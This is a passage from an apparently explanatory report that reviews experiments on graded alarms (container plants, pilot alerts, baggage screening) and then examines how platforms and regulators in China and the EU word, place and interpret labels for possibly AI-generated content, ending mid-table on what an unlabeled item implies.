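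People given two levels of warning still ignored many alerts, answering only 47% of them, but they mostly ignored the ones most likely to be false. They also made fewer wrong decisions, completed more orders and trusted the system more than people given a single warning. Wiczorek and Manzey had predicted the higher trust, reasoning that a warning of a possible fault does not look like a mistake if there is no fault.

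Half of the participants could also open a picture of the container, which always settled whether it was faulty. Those with a single alarm checked 92% of alarms. Those with two levels checked 92% of warnings but only 37% of alarms, and acted on the rest immediately. Both groups made equally few wrong decisions, but the group with two levels still completed more orders. For a reviewer who can investigate, the benefit of grading may be time saved rather than better judgements. This benefit may also depend on how easy checking is, because these checks were quick and conclusive.

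### One, two or three levels of alert

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk then tested whether more levels help more, using the same plant without the pictures. They divided 44 students among a single red alarm, a system with yellow and red alerts, and a system with yellow, amber and red alerts. They call these two-, three- and four-stage systems because they count the green light as a stage. The messages for the three alerts described a container's molecular weight as "potentially too high", "probably too high" or "too high". Before the main task, participants practised with feedback and learned the true predictive values.

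All three systems flagged 68 containers in 100, of which 29 were faulty. One more faulty container got a green light.

| System | Alert | Number of alerts | Share that were right | Alerts answered, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single alarm | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
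| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Each extra warning level significantly reduced the number of wrong decisions, because there were fewer needless repairs. Wiczorek and colleagues found no significant reduction in misses, which they describe as the more safety-relevant error.

Participants could not tell a true alert from a false one of the same colour, so the number of alerts they answered can be used to roughly estimate their errors. They made about 35 wrong decisions with a single alarm, 22 with two levels and 18 with three, by this estimate. The estimated misses are about 13, 12 and 9, respectively. With roughly 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real difference of that size.

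Participants lost two points for either kind of mistake, so the best policy was to answer alerts that were right more than half the time and ignore those that were right less often. The single alarm was right only 43% of the time, so participants would have done best to ignore all 68 alarms. They would then have made 29 wrong decisions, fewer than they actually made. With two levels, the best policy was to answer red alerts and ignore yellow ones, which would have led to 17 wrong decisions. Adding a third level, amber, could not reduce that number, because amber alerts were right exactly half the time and it made no difference whether people answered them.

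The third level therefore added nothing that an ideal participant could use, but people did better with it, apparently because they had responded to 12 of the 52 yellow warnings in the two-level system when they should have responded to none. When the designers moved the more doubtful containers into their own category, people ignored nearly all of them.

The best number of levels changes if misses are worse than needless repairs. The next table counts each needless repair as a penalty of 1 and gives the lowest total penalty possible under the rule. The last column adds a single alarm with a higher threshold, which sounds only for containers that would be rated red or amber in the three-level system.

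| Cost of a miss | Act above | Single alarm | Two levels | Three levels | Single alarm, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 29 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| 2 | 33% | 39 | 32 | 23 | 23 |
| 3 | 25% | 39 | 39 | 29 | 29 |
| 9 | 10% | 39 | 39 | 39 | 65 |

When a miss is nine times as bad as a needless repair, every alert is worth acting on, so levels don't help someone whose only choice is whether to repair. Three levels are never worse than the alternatives in any row, but a single threshold chosen for that row can do just as well.

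### Several levels may work as one threshold

Wiczorek and colleagues noticed that people with three levels may have used the system as a single alarm with a higher threshold, since they treated yellow like green and mostly treated amber like red. If so, a designer could get the same benefit by raising the threshold of a single alarm.

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) tested this in *Do we really need more stages?* by adding a fourth system to the comparison, a single alarm with its threshold between yellow and amber. Its alarms were right 69% of the time. Sixty students each used one of the four systems, again with equal penalties for both kinds of error and no way to check.

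People using the single alarm with the higher threshold separated faulty containers from sound ones better than any other group and had the fewest misses. This is surprising, because raising the threshold makes the alarm itself miss more. Based on figures from the earlier experiment, it would fail to flag about 7 of the 30 faulty containers, compared with 1 at the lower threshold. But everyone who used it made the same number of each kind of error, so they apparently followed the alarm every time. The lower-threshold alarm flagged more faulty containers, but people ignored many of its warnings.

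The three-level system came second. As expected, 10 of its 14 users ignored nearly all the yellow warnings, and half responded to nearly all the amber ones. The two-level system did not perform significantly better than the ordinary single alarm, which weakens the case based on the earlier experiments.

Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *The more the better?*, compared two, three and four levels of alert with 48 participants. People made more correct decisions with three or four levels than with two, but four were no better than three. They suggest that three levels plus a green light works best. However, the study did not include a single warning with a higher threshold, so it is unclear whether people benefited from the levels or from a better cutoff between alerts to answer and alerts to ignore.

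The payoffs that Zirk and colleagues chose arguably suited the higher threshold. In most safety settings a miss is much worse than a false alarm, and in the last row of the table the higher threshold is the worst choice, with a total of 65 against 39 for the lower threshold. But the 39 assumes that people answer every alarm. If they answered only 38 of 68, as they did in the 2014 comparison, the total would be about 137. With three levels and the responses from that comparison, it would be about 88. People would presumably answer more alarms if misses had worse consequences for them, but these experiments do not show how many more. A designer who sets a low threshold to be safe is relying on people to answer alarms that are usually false.

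Zirk and colleagues doubt that many developers would adopt the higher threshold, because developers could be held responsible for events their alarm missed. They recommend three levels as a compromise. On their own evidence, users would do better with the simpler alarm, though three levels may suit a company worried about blame.

### When the levels are too similar

Some experiments found no benefit from graded warnings. Wickens and Colcombe tested collision alerts for student pilots, including a graded version that added a milder alert for aircraft that would pass close to the limit of the pilot's protected airspace. They expected the graded version to help pilots divide their attention, but found no general benefit and some costs. In their first experiment, pilots flew less accurately with graded alerts, with an average tracking error of 282 compared with 265. In the second, graded visual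 alerts slowed responses when the flying task was difficult.

This may be because the graded alert gave pilots an extra signal to interpret, while its top level was hardly more reliable than the single alert. The top level was right 81% of the time in the first experiment and 71% in the second, compared with 78% and 72% for the single alert. In the Berlin experiments, by contrast, the single alert was right 43% of the time and the top level of the graded alert 88%.

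Larger differences between levels produce larger effects. In *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator*, Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues (2012) gave 60 students either a single alarm that was right half the time or a graded one whose alarms were right 90% of the time and whose warnings were right 10% of the time. Students had to decide which alerts to investigate, then diagnose the fault from a set of indicators. For one of the two faults, they scored 0.92 on choosing alerts with the graded alarm and 0.47 with the single one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The comparison favors the graded alarm, because a single alarm that is right half the time gives no basis for choosing. Once students had looked at the indicators, the gap narrowed, with scores of 0.97 for the graded alarm and 0.92 for the single one.

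Ragsdale and colleagues also found that students with graded alarms sometimes skipped the indicators after a mild warning, and so missed information that would have helped them with the next fault. A low warning level can lead people to ignore an item that the designer wanted them to look at quickly.

Graded alarms seem to help most when a single alarm would usually be false. Clark and Bustamante had 40 students monitor engine alarms while flying a simulated aircraft in which real malfunctions occurred at a rate of either 10% or 90%. With graded alarms, the students decided more accurately which alarms to acknowledge, especially at the 10% rate. This makes sense because when nine in ten alarms are right, people can simply acknowledge all of them.

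Many flags on AI systems concern much rarer risks, and a graded warning designed for common risks would fail on them. Suppose the Berlin system, built for a plant where 30% of containers were faulty, moved to one where 1% were. Its red alarms would be right about 14% of the time, down from 88%, and its yellow warnings about 1% of the time, no better than picking a container at random. The designer would have to raise the threshold for red alarms so that people could act on them without checking, and fewer faulty containers would then get a red alarm.

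### A recent test in baggage screening

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, varied the kind of alarm and the system's reliability. Students looked for knives, guns and other forbidden items in X-ray images of bags, 30% of which contained one. The single alarm showed "Danger" or "Safe", and the graded version added "Warning" and "Possible safe". The system was right on 70%, 80% or 90% of images, depending on the group.

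At 90% reliability, people did significantly worse with the graded alarm than with the single one. Their average sensitivity, a measure of how well they separated bags with forbidden items from bags without, was 1.87, while the system alone would have scored 2.56. At 70% and 80%, performance with the two alarms did not differ significantly. Zhou concludes that graded alarms suit less reliable systems and single alarms suit very accurate ones.

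Eighteen usable datasets, six at each level of reliability, are too few to establish this advice, though it is plausible. One or two people who misunderstood the extra messages could account for much of the drop at 90% reliability. At low reliability, the performance results showed no clear advantage for graded alarms, so the recommendation to use them there rests on interviews and on trust ratings that did not differ significantly. Zhou also excluded one participant for being less accurate than the system. This removed the same kind of result that the study reports as its main finding, because the average score with the graded alarm at 90% reliability was also below the system's.

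This study is also hard to compare with the Berlin ones because the tasks differed. The screeners could examine every bag themselves, while the plant operators in most of the Berlin experiments had only the alert. Zhou's graded version also split the "Safe" message, which may have prompted people to second-guess the system on bags it had correctly cleared. The experiment cannot separate the effect of adding a level above the threshold from that of adding one below it.

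### Matching levels to actions

Extra warning levels are most useful when each calls for a different action. Someone overseeing an AI agent might let low-risk actions run, check medium-risk ones and block high-risk ones. Three levels make sense here if the checks prevent enough harm to justify the time they take. If the overseer can only approve or block, a single well-placed threshold is simpler and probably works better.

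A video label leaves viewers to decide what to do. Having both a "suspected AI" label and a firmer one would be useful if the first led people to look for the original source before sharing and the second led them not to share the video as real footage. If people respond to both the same way, the extra level only makes the labels harder to understand.

Levels can also help when people share a classifier but its mistakes have different consequences for each of them. Google's filters let developers choose whether to block content when the probability of harm is high, at least medium, or at least low. Google says that someone writing video game dialogue, for example, might accept more content rated as dangerous than other developers would. Each developer still uses one threshold for each kind of harm, and the people using the finished product don't have to see the levels.

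## Wording labels for content that may be AI-generated

A label for content that may be AI-generated can express how sure the system is, what evidence it has, or how much of the item AI made. "Probably AI-generated" expresses confidence, "The uploader says this is AI-generated" gives the evidence, and "Edited with AI" describes the extent. These vary independently. If a photographer admits using AI to remove a lamppost, AI was certainly involved but made very little of the picture. If a detector gives an essay a 60% probability of being entirely AI-written, the system is far from sure, but AI is suspected of writing all of it.

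The label "AI" alone doesn't show how AI was used, and people may guess wrong. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) cites an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which people were sceptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated because they assumed AI had done all the work.

The evidence is usually one of four kinds. Metadata is information stored with a file, such as a signed record that an image generator made it. It is precise but easily lost, for example when someone takes a screenshot. A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content, such as in an image's pixels or a text's choice of words. It survives more copying and editing, but each company's watermark generally needs its own detector. The third kind is an uploader's own declaration that they used AI. Finally, a statistical detector looks for traces that AI tools tend to leave.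 It works without anyone's cooperation, but it is generally the least reliable of the four.

### Score bands in AI-text detectors

OpenAI released a classifier for AI-written text in January 2023 that sorted documents into five bands, from "very unlikely" to "likely" AI-generated. In the company's tests, it called 26% of AI-written texts "likely" AI-written and labeled 9% of human-written texts as AI-written. At those rates, if 20% of documents were AI-written, about 42% of flagged documents would be AI-written. "Likely" described a high score, but most readers would take it to mean that AI probably wrote the document. OpenAI withdrew the classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

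Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check students' work, reports the percentage of a document's text that its detector attributes to AI. A teacher could easily misread "30%" as a 30% chance that the student cheated. In 2024 the company replaced scores from 1% to 19% with an asterisk because false alarms are more common in that range. This protects students from some weak accusations, but teachers can still see that the detector found something and can no longer see how little it found.

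### China's three grades of evidence

Chinese law bases the wording of labels on the type of evidence. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which took effect on September 1, 2025, require companies whose tools generate content to identify it as AI-generated in the file's metadata and, in many cases, to add a visible label. Platforms that distribute the content must check the metadata and label each item according to what they find.

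| What the platform finds | What it tells the public | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata that clearly identifies the content as AI-generated | It is AI-generated | Confirmed |
| No such metadata, but the user declares that it is AI-generated | It may be AI-generated | Possible |
| Neither of these, but a visible AI label or other traces of AI generation | It is suspected of being AI-generated | Suspected |

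The names of the grades come from Inside Privacy (2025), a blog by the law firm Covington. The rules do not tie the grades to probabilities, although the names look like levels of a graded warning, and the order of the grades is sometimes odd. For example, people who declare that they used AI are usually telling the truth, because they have little to gain by lying unless they are posting genuine but embarrassing footage that they want others to think is fake. Yet the platform must tell viewers only that the content "may be" AI-generated.

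The lowest grade, "suspected", covers very different cases. A video with an AI company's logo in the corner is almost certainly AI-generated, while one showing oddly smooth skin may just have a filter. Both get this label if the metadata is missing and the uploader has declared nothing. Viewers may also not realize that "possible" is meant to be stronger than "suspected", because "suspected" may well sound more certain in ordinary speech. It also suggests that the uploader has something to hide.

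The platform must also add its finding, including the grade, to the file's metadata, according to Inside Privacy. This helps the next platform only if it takes the grade into account. If it checks only whether the metadata mentions AI, it could treat content that the first platform only suspected was AI-generated as confirmed.

### How viewers respond to "suspected AI"

In *The paradox of AI content labeling* (2026), Gong, Peng and colleagues tested a label similar to China's lowest grade. In their first study, 371 people each watched three short videos in a simulation of Bilibili, a Chinese video site. The videos were openly about AI, on topics such as making realistic clips with the video generator Sora 2. Under the title, one group saw "Content generated by AI", another saw "Suspected AI, please verify", and a third saw no label. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how certain they were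 about how the videos had been made and how much they intended to avoid similar content.

| Label | Certainty about how the video was made | Intention to avoid such content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.98 | 3.37 |
| "Content generated by AI" | 5.60 | 3.67 |
| "Suspected AI, please verify" | 3.76 | 4.05 |

Avoidance was significantly higher with the "suspected" label than with the clear label or no label. The difference between the clear label and no label could have been due to chance.

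The second study, with 389 people, simulated Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The researchers also varied whether the label matched how the video was made and whether the video was openly about AI. The "suspected" label had a larger effect than in the first study, with average avoidance of 4.45 compared with 3.23 for no label. A clear label again made no significant difference. People were more inclined to avoid content when the labeling didn't match the video (3.96, against 3.31 when it did) and when the video was not openly about AI (3.81, against 3.50).

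Gong and colleagues attribute the results to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. In their explanation, a viewer who sees a convincing video with a warning that it may not be real scrolls on to escape the conflict. In the second study, discomfort ratings averaged 5.44 with the "suspected" label, 4.16 with the clear label and 3.79 with no label. People who reported more discomfort also reported more avoidance.

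This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the label increased avoidance. Participants rated their discomfort and their avoidance in the same questionnaire, so the correlation does not show that one caused the other. One of the three discomfort questions was whether the video made people question their beliefs about its authenticity, which a warning about possible fakes should do. When the label was accurate and the video was openly about AI, the first study found an effect through discomfort, but in the second study that effect was not clearly different from zero.

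The certainty ratings suggest that uncertainty alone does not make people avoid a video. People who saw no label were the least certain how the videos had been made, but they avoided them the least. The "suspected" label may have increased avoidance by drawing attention to the doubt, or by giving viewers the extra task of verifying the video. The clear label included no such request, and the experiments did not test "Suspected AI" without it.

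### Is avoiding doubtful content a mistake?

Someone watching short videos for fun can sensibly skip a doubtful one, because there is always another to watch and checking the source would take longer than watching the clip. Gong and colleagues, however, treat avoidance mainly as a drawback of vague labels.

Some careful behavior also counted as avoidance. For example, participants were asked whether they would accept this type of content "selectively", which a well-informed viewer might do. In the first study, the average for the "suspected" label was 4.05, almost exactly the middle of the scale, so participants on average showed no strong intention to avoid the content. They were also reporting their intentions, which may differ from what they do when scrolling.

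People avoided suspected AI videos more than confirmed ones, which is harder to explain as caution. If they only wanted to avoid fakes, they would have more reason to skip a video that was certainly AI-generated. One possible reason is that viewers can enjoy a confirmed AI video as animation or study how someone made it, while a doubtful clip is difficult to enjoy as fiction or to trust as a record of real events.

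The harm from avoiding labeled videos depends on what people skip. A viewer who skips a genuine cat video loses almost nothing. But when a detector wrongly labels genuine footage of a flood or of police violence, people who scroll past it miss something important, and the person who filmed it loses an audience. The "suspected" label also affected videos that didn't deserve it. In the second study, its effect on avoidance did not differ significantly between matching and mismatched labels, although it caused more discomfort when it was mismatched.

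For news, it matters more whether anyone checks the footage. Viewers saw a label with a request to verify the video, but Gong and colleagues did not measure whether they did. If a few viewers looked for the original source and the rest moved on without sharing the clip, the label might be working as intended. But if everyone moved on, it would have reduced the audience for true and false footage alike.

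Gong and colleagues recommend that platforms show a label only when they are confident enough to state that the content is AI-generated. They also want regulators to favor provenance, meaning verified records of where content came from, over statistical detection. The alarm experiments give some support for raising the threshold, since people did best with a single alarm that was usually right. But a platform could also get the lower avoidance by changing "suspected AI" to "generated by AI" without improving its evidence. The platform would then be making a false statement, rather than expressing doubt, about everyone the detector had wrongly flagged.

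### The EU's rules on detection results

The European Union has also moved from showing confidence toward naming the evidence. Its AI Act requires companies to make AI-generated content detectable, and a code of practice published in June 2026 describes how they can comply. The code is voluntary, according to the European Commission's Q&A page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The legal duties behind it began to apply in August 2026, though systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply.

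*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, requires companies that sign it to offer a tool for checking whether their own system generated or altered an item. The tool must be free for most uses. Where technically feasible, each result must indicate whether it rests on metadata, a watermark, forensic detection or another technique. Forensic detection is the code's name for methods that need no mark, such as statistical detection.

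The code originally called for more information about confidence. *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, December 2025) required a tool that let people verify content "with confidence scores". Its glossary did not define the term, so a company could have shown the probability that an item was AI-generated, the strength of a watermark match or a raw score. These numbers can differ widely, as the earlier sections show.

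The European Commission's March 2026 draft, *Bozza Codice di condotta su trasparenza contenuti IA* (2026), required only an "indication of the confidence" in a result, and only where technically feasible. It also added a duty to name the technique, which the final code kept while dropping the requirement to show confidence. Companies may still include further details, but the code encourages them to show detailed results in tiers to avoid "overwhelming end-users with possibly confusing information". Worries about confusion may also explain why the confidence requirement was dropped.

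The final code deals with unreliable results mainly by limiting who can see them. Companies must watermark free-form text, such as a chatbot's answer, if it is longer than about 200 tokens (words or parts of words). Watermarks are less reliable in shorter texts, so companies may restrict access to the detector to verified experts, including journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and regulators. The restriction must end once better detectors become standard.

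The same exception applies to forensic detection, which the code does not treat as mature enough to meet the law's requirements. The December draft would have required companies that provide AI models to build forensic detectors, but the final code makes this optional.

Restricting weak results to experts makes sense if they can interpret them and have other evidence to combine them with. A fact-checker, unlike most viewers, can contact the person who filmed a video. But journalists and teachers cannot tell from their professional expertise how often a watermark detector is wrong. Companies must measure their error rates on content of different lengths and types, yet the rules for displaying results do not require them to show those rates beside a result.

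The restriction could also put accused people at a disadvantage. The experts who can get access include educational organizations, so a university might see a low-confidence result about an essay, and the essay's author could not check that result. If an institution uses such a result against someone, it should at least show them the result and its error rate.

The drafts also changed how labels describe the extent of AI use. The December draft required publishers of deepfakes, meaning realistic but false images, audio or video, to distinguish "fully AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" content. The "AI-assisted" category was very broad, ranging from replacing someone's face to removing background noise in a way that made an interview seem to take place somewhere else.

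The final code requires only an "AI" icon or an equivalent label. It encourages publishers to also state whether AI generated or modified the content, and what it changed, such as a face. What it changed is probably the most useful detail, because the amount of AI content doesn't reliably indicate how misleading an item is. Changing one word in a recorded speech can reverse its meaning, while an AI-generated background may not matter.

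### What a definite AI label does to belief

Even when a label makes clear where content came from, people may take it as a comment on whether the content is true. The EU code states that disclosure of AI use is not meant to inform people about trustworthiness. In mid-2024, Wang and colleagues tested whether people distinguish between origin and truth, using a random sample of 3,861 British adults.

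Participants read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of their circumstances, on a page that looked like BBC News. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence stating that ChatGPT had generated it. The article was otherwise the same. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. It also slightly reduced interest in the policy, by 0.096 points on a four-point scale, but had no detectable effect on support for the policy or on general concern about misinformation.

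Half of the participants read a short explanation of generative AI and its use in journalism before they read the article. The explanation made the label less damaging, although Wang and colleagues had expected it to do the opposite. Going by their figures, the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points without the explanation and about 0.08 points with it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanation made AI-written news seem more normal. Far more people have used chatbots since the study, so the label's effect may now be smaller, though the study covers only one article at one point in time.

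Even a small average penalty is a problem when the label is wrong. Only the label gave participants a reason to doubt the article, so a human writer whose accurate work was given the same label by mistake could expect a similar penalty. The experiment did not test a label expressing doubt, so it does not show whether "may be AI-generated" would harm that writer less.

More detail can make a label easier to understand without changing what people believe. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*) showed 105 people, nearly all undergraduates, six AI-generated images with labels of three lengths. The shortest said "AI-generated". The middle one added a description of the image and the name of the AI model, and the longest also warned that the image might not accurately represent real events.

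Participants rated the longest label as clearer than the shortest (by 0.70 points out of 5), more informative (by 1.15) and more trustworthy (by 0.55). But the amount of detail didn't significantly affect how believable or manipulated the images seemed, or whether people intended to like, share or comment on them or look for more information. The subject of the image mattered more. Participants found pictures of protests, police and robot troops less believable than landscapes, animals and portraits, and were more inclined to look for more information about them.

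Chen and colleagues conclude that platforms can use detailed labels without losing engagement. Their results also suggest that more detail may not make people more careful. The longest label explicitly warned that the image might not show reality, yet people were no less likely to believe the image and no more likely to investigate it. The study used only six images, so it could have missed a small effect. Every AI image had a label, so the study can't show what effect labeling itself had.

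The extra detail described the image and the model, not how anyone knew that AI had made the image. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier study by Feng and colleagues that is closer to that question. In that study, provenance information lowered people's trust, particularly in media that might deceive them. This is some evidence that knowing where content came from can affect people's judgments when it gives them a specific reason for doubt.

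### Should the public see the evidence or a probability?

A probability shows viewers directly how likely it is that the content is AI-generated. Naming the evidence instead leaves them to work out how reliable it is, and most people don't know how often a watermark detector makes mistakes. People given hit rates in the drone experiment by Du and colleagues had a similar problem, and they checked far more than they needed to. "Based on forensic detection" is even less helpful than a hit rate because it contains no number. It also hides whether an item barely passed the detector's threshold or far exceeded it, which a calibrated probability would show.

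Few platforms are likely to have detectors whose probabilities stay accurate. New AI models appear, people try to avoid detection, and the share of content that is AI-generated changes, which means the probabilities need correcting each time. A label that states the evidence, such as "This file carries a watermark from Google", would remain true even if the number of AI-generated posts doubled next month, provided that the detector read the watermark correctly.

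The names of different kinds of evidence can also imply very different probabilities. Suppose a watermark detector catches 90% of items with a certain watermark and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest. If 1% of posts carry the watermark, about 99% of its flags are right, and if 20% carry it, nearly all are. For the classifier in the earlier screening example, 16% of flags were right at the lower base rate and 83% at the higher one. A platform could reasonably describe the watermark result as a fact in both settings, but it would need to word the classifier's result differently in each.

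Evidence is also easier to dispute than a probability. A creator who sees "82% likely to be AI-generated" can only insist that the number is wrong. If the label cites metadata from a photo editor, the creator can explain that they used its AI tool to remove noise, and viewers can decide whether that matters to them. A label based on a statistical detector, such as "our software found signs of AI", doesn't identify anything the creator could explain, which is another reason to be more cautious about showing such results in public.

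On balance, naming the evidence seems better for metadata, watermarks and declarations, as long as the label uses ordinary language. Viewers need no technical knowledge to understand "The uploader says AI was used", and the label shows them who made the claim. China's wording for the same case, that the content "may be" AI-generated, is less informative and makes the uploader's admission sound doubtful.

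A label that only names statistical detection as its basis tells the public too little, and a precise percentage would often be misleading. A platform that wants to use statistical detection for public labels should first check a sample of flagged posts to see how often the flags are right. If 95% are right, a plain label such as "Our software found strong signs of AI" is defensible, ideally with the measured figure one tap away. If only 60% are right, a public label would be wrong on about four in ten labeled posts, so the flags are more useful to reviewers, who can look for other evidence.

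This is an untested judgment. Gong and colleagues compared a doubtful label with a definite one, and Chen and colleagues compared short labels with long ones. Neither compared a label that gives the evidence with one that gives a probability. An experiment could compare the two by showing people the same videos with "The uploader says this is AI-generated", "95% likely to be AI-generated" or both, and measuring whether they believed, shared or checked the videos they should have.

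The wording matters most when the evidence conflicts. An uploader may insist that a video is genuine while a detector rates it as likely AI-generated. A single probability would hide this disagreement. A label such as "Our software found signs of AI, but the uploader says none was used" is longer, but it shows both claims.

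## Where a label appears and what its absence suggests

A label's wording matters only if people see it, and placement largely determines who does. Placement may also affect how sure the system seems, because people expect a platform to interrupt them only for a good reason. When some posts carry labels, viewers may draw conclusions about the posts without them.

### From a blocking screen to no label

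The table lists the main placements, from most to least disruptive. The last column is a judgment about how viewers are likely to interpret each one, and experiments support only parts of it.

| Placement | Cost to the viewer | Likely impression |
|---|---|---|
| Screen that blocks the content | Reading a warning and clicking before seeing anything | The system is almost certain, or the danger is severe |
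| Overlay on the content | A glance, and sometimes part of the picture | The system is sure enough to mark the picture itself |
| Line beside the content | A glance, for viewers who notice it | This is a fact about the post that may not matter much |
| Entry in a menu | A tap or two, and a reason to look | This is a technical detail |
| Nothing | None | The system found nothing, or someone has confirmed that the item is genuine |

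An interruption can mislead people because the decision to show it depends on both how likely harm is and how severe it would be. When missing a harmful item is much worse than blocking a safe one, a platform can reasonably block items that are probably safe. Viewers see only the blocking screen and may well assume that harm is likely.

### Blocking screens and inline warnings

*Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (Kaiser, Wei and colleagues, 2020) compared a blocking screen with a warning beside a search result. Forty students each looked up four facts on Google, using either of two named websites for each fact. In two of the searches, one of the websites carried a disinformation warning. Half the students saw an icon and a line of text next to the search result, and the other half saw a red blocking screen after clicking the result.

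The students clicked past the inline warning in 33 of 40 cases and past the blocking screen in 18 of 40. They visited the other website in 11 cases with the inline warning and 23 with the blocking screen. Much of the difference came from whether they noticed the warning. Of the 20 students with inline warnings, 13 did not realize they had seen a warning about disinformation. All 20 students with blocking screens noticed them, but only 12 understood them. Seven thought the screen was about a virus or some other threat and quickly went back without reading it.

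A second experiment tested eight blocking screens on 238 online workers. When a screen appeared, 86% of them visited another source, compared with 19% in searches without a warning. The wording made no detectable difference. The least informative screen, which had a skull and the words "WARNING: This website is dangerous," scored −1.94 for comprehension among liberal participants, on a scale from −2 to 2. The best-understood screen scored 1.41. Yet 85% of those who saw the least informative screen visited another source, compared with 87% of those who saw the best-understood one. Results for conservatives also showed no significant difference.

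Kaiser and colleagues suspect that the screens worked mainly through friction, with people turning back because continuing was a nuisance. They did not test this directly. Only 39 liberal participants saw the best-understood screen, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of wording. Turning back was also unusually easy, because other search results with the same answer were one click away. Someone who wants to watch a particular video has more reason to click through.

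These results suggest that a blocking screen is a poor way to express doubt. If people turn back whatever the wording, "This may be AI-generated" would probably drive away about as many viewers as "This is AI-generated". The experiments did not measure how certain the warnings seemed, so people may have acted alike without feeling equally sure, but the effect on the person whose content is flagged is similar either way. In the earlier screening example, where 16% of flags were right, a blocking screen would turn people away from about five safe items for every risky one.

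False alarms may also make later warnings less effective. Seven of the 40 students distrusted browser warnings because of earlier false alarms or overly strict filters on school and other networks. Blocking screens therefore make sense when flags are usually right, or when the danger is serious enough to justify many needless interruptions.

### Ten designs for an AI label

Labels on AI-generated images usually interrupt much less. *Labeling Synthetic Content* (Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues, 2025) tested ten designs on 911 people in August 2024. The designs varied in tone (from "Deepfake" to neutral wording), icon and color, position, and amount of detail. Everyone saw the same eight social media images, four real and four AI-generated or edited. A control group saw them without labels, and each of the other groups saw one design on all eight.

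Every label design made people more inclined to believe that AI had made or significantly altered the images. The two most effective both read "Made with AI", one at the bottom of the image and the other at the top with a diamond-shaped icon. Belief averaged 3.50 and 3.46 out of 5, so whether clear words appear at the top or bottom seems to matter little. But the experiment can't isolate the effect of position, because each design combined several features. The choice of design explained less than 1% of the variation in belief.

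Average trust in the label ranged from 3.00 to 3.44, depending on the design. The most trusted design used Content Credentials, a standard for recording a file's origin and editing history, and listed details about the image. But it was among the less effective designs at conveying that AI was involved, and some participants said there was too much to read. The group that saw it was the smallest, with 62 people compared with 81 to 98 in the others. The researchers excluded people who failed a question about the label's content, so those who remained may have been unusually careful readers.

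Gamage and colleagues write in their discussion that the least trusted label was a red "Deepfake content" label that covered part of the picture, but it ranked fifth of the ten in their own averages, at 3.20. Participants' comments are still a reason to avoid it, because several found "deepfake" ambiguous and many wanted labels that were visible without covering the image.

Labels did not significantly affect how likely people said they were to like, comment on or share the images. This is weak evidence that labels don't affect engagement, because the control group had only about 80 people and the average likelihood of liking an image was only about 1.7 out of 5 even without labels, which left little room for it to fall. A separate experiment with written messages had similar results. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues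 (2025) found that 94.6% of people who saw a label naming a human or AI author believed it, but the labels did not significantly change their opinions of the policies discussed, their judgments of accuracy or their willingness to share the messages.

Participants often believed the labels on the four real images too, and one wrote that the label had made them reconsider photos they had thought were genuine. An unobtrusive label can therefore harm an honest photographer as much as a prominent label can, provided that people notice it.

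### Placement rules and platform practice

The EU's code of practice on AI-generated content, by Bontcheva and colleagues, requires deepfakes and some published text to carry a label that people can recognize immediately, without tapping anything or paying sustained attention. The label must be in the content or appear to be, for instance as an overlay in the top right corner. On a video, it must appear at the start, again after any interruption such as an advertising break, and at regular intervals where possible. Repeating the label helps people who join a live stream late or see only a clip. Text needs a label near the top, and audio needs a spoken disclaimer or another recognizable sound at the beginning.

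An "AI" entry in a menu would not meet these rules, but optional details about what AI changed can go in a second layer that viewers open. The rules are more flexible for artistic and satirical works, so that a label does not spoil them.

Under the code, a label's prominence does not depend on how certain anyone is. This makes sense for the people it covers, since someone who makes a deepfake knows that it is one. A platform that relies on a detector can be uncertain, but the labeling duty generally does not apply to it. Garina (2026) reports in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that draft guidelines exclude companies that only host or distribute other people's content. Large platforms have separate duties under the EU's Digital Services Act.

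Platforms have mainly based a label's prominence on how much AI was used. In September 2024, Meta announced that it would move its "AI info" label into a post's menu when its systems detected that AI had only edited the content. Content that an AI tool had generated kept a visible label. YouTube similarly divides its disclosures between visible labels and the expanded description.

Putting the label for small edits in a menu spares viewers a visible label on every retouched holiday photo. But small edits can also mislead, and a viewer would have to suspect the picture before opening the menu. People who already suspect it need the label least, and the label is almost no use to everyone else because they won't see it.

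### What a missing label should mean

People make an inference from absence when they treat a missing label as evidence about an item. This is often reasonable. Suppose 30% of images on a site are AI-made, and the site labels 60% of these and never labels a real image by mistake. Of 1,000 images, 300 are AI-made, and 180 of those have labels. The other 120 are among the 820 unlabeled images, so about 15% of unlabeled images are still AI-made, compared with 30% of all images.

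This share is one minus the negative predictive value. A viewer who knew these rates should lower their estimate from 30% to 15% on seeing no label. Someone who ignored the missing label would be too suspicious, and someone who took it as proof that the image was real would be too trusting. How far to update depends on how much the site catches:

| AI-made images that get a label | Unlabeled images that are AI-made |
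|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 90% | 4% |

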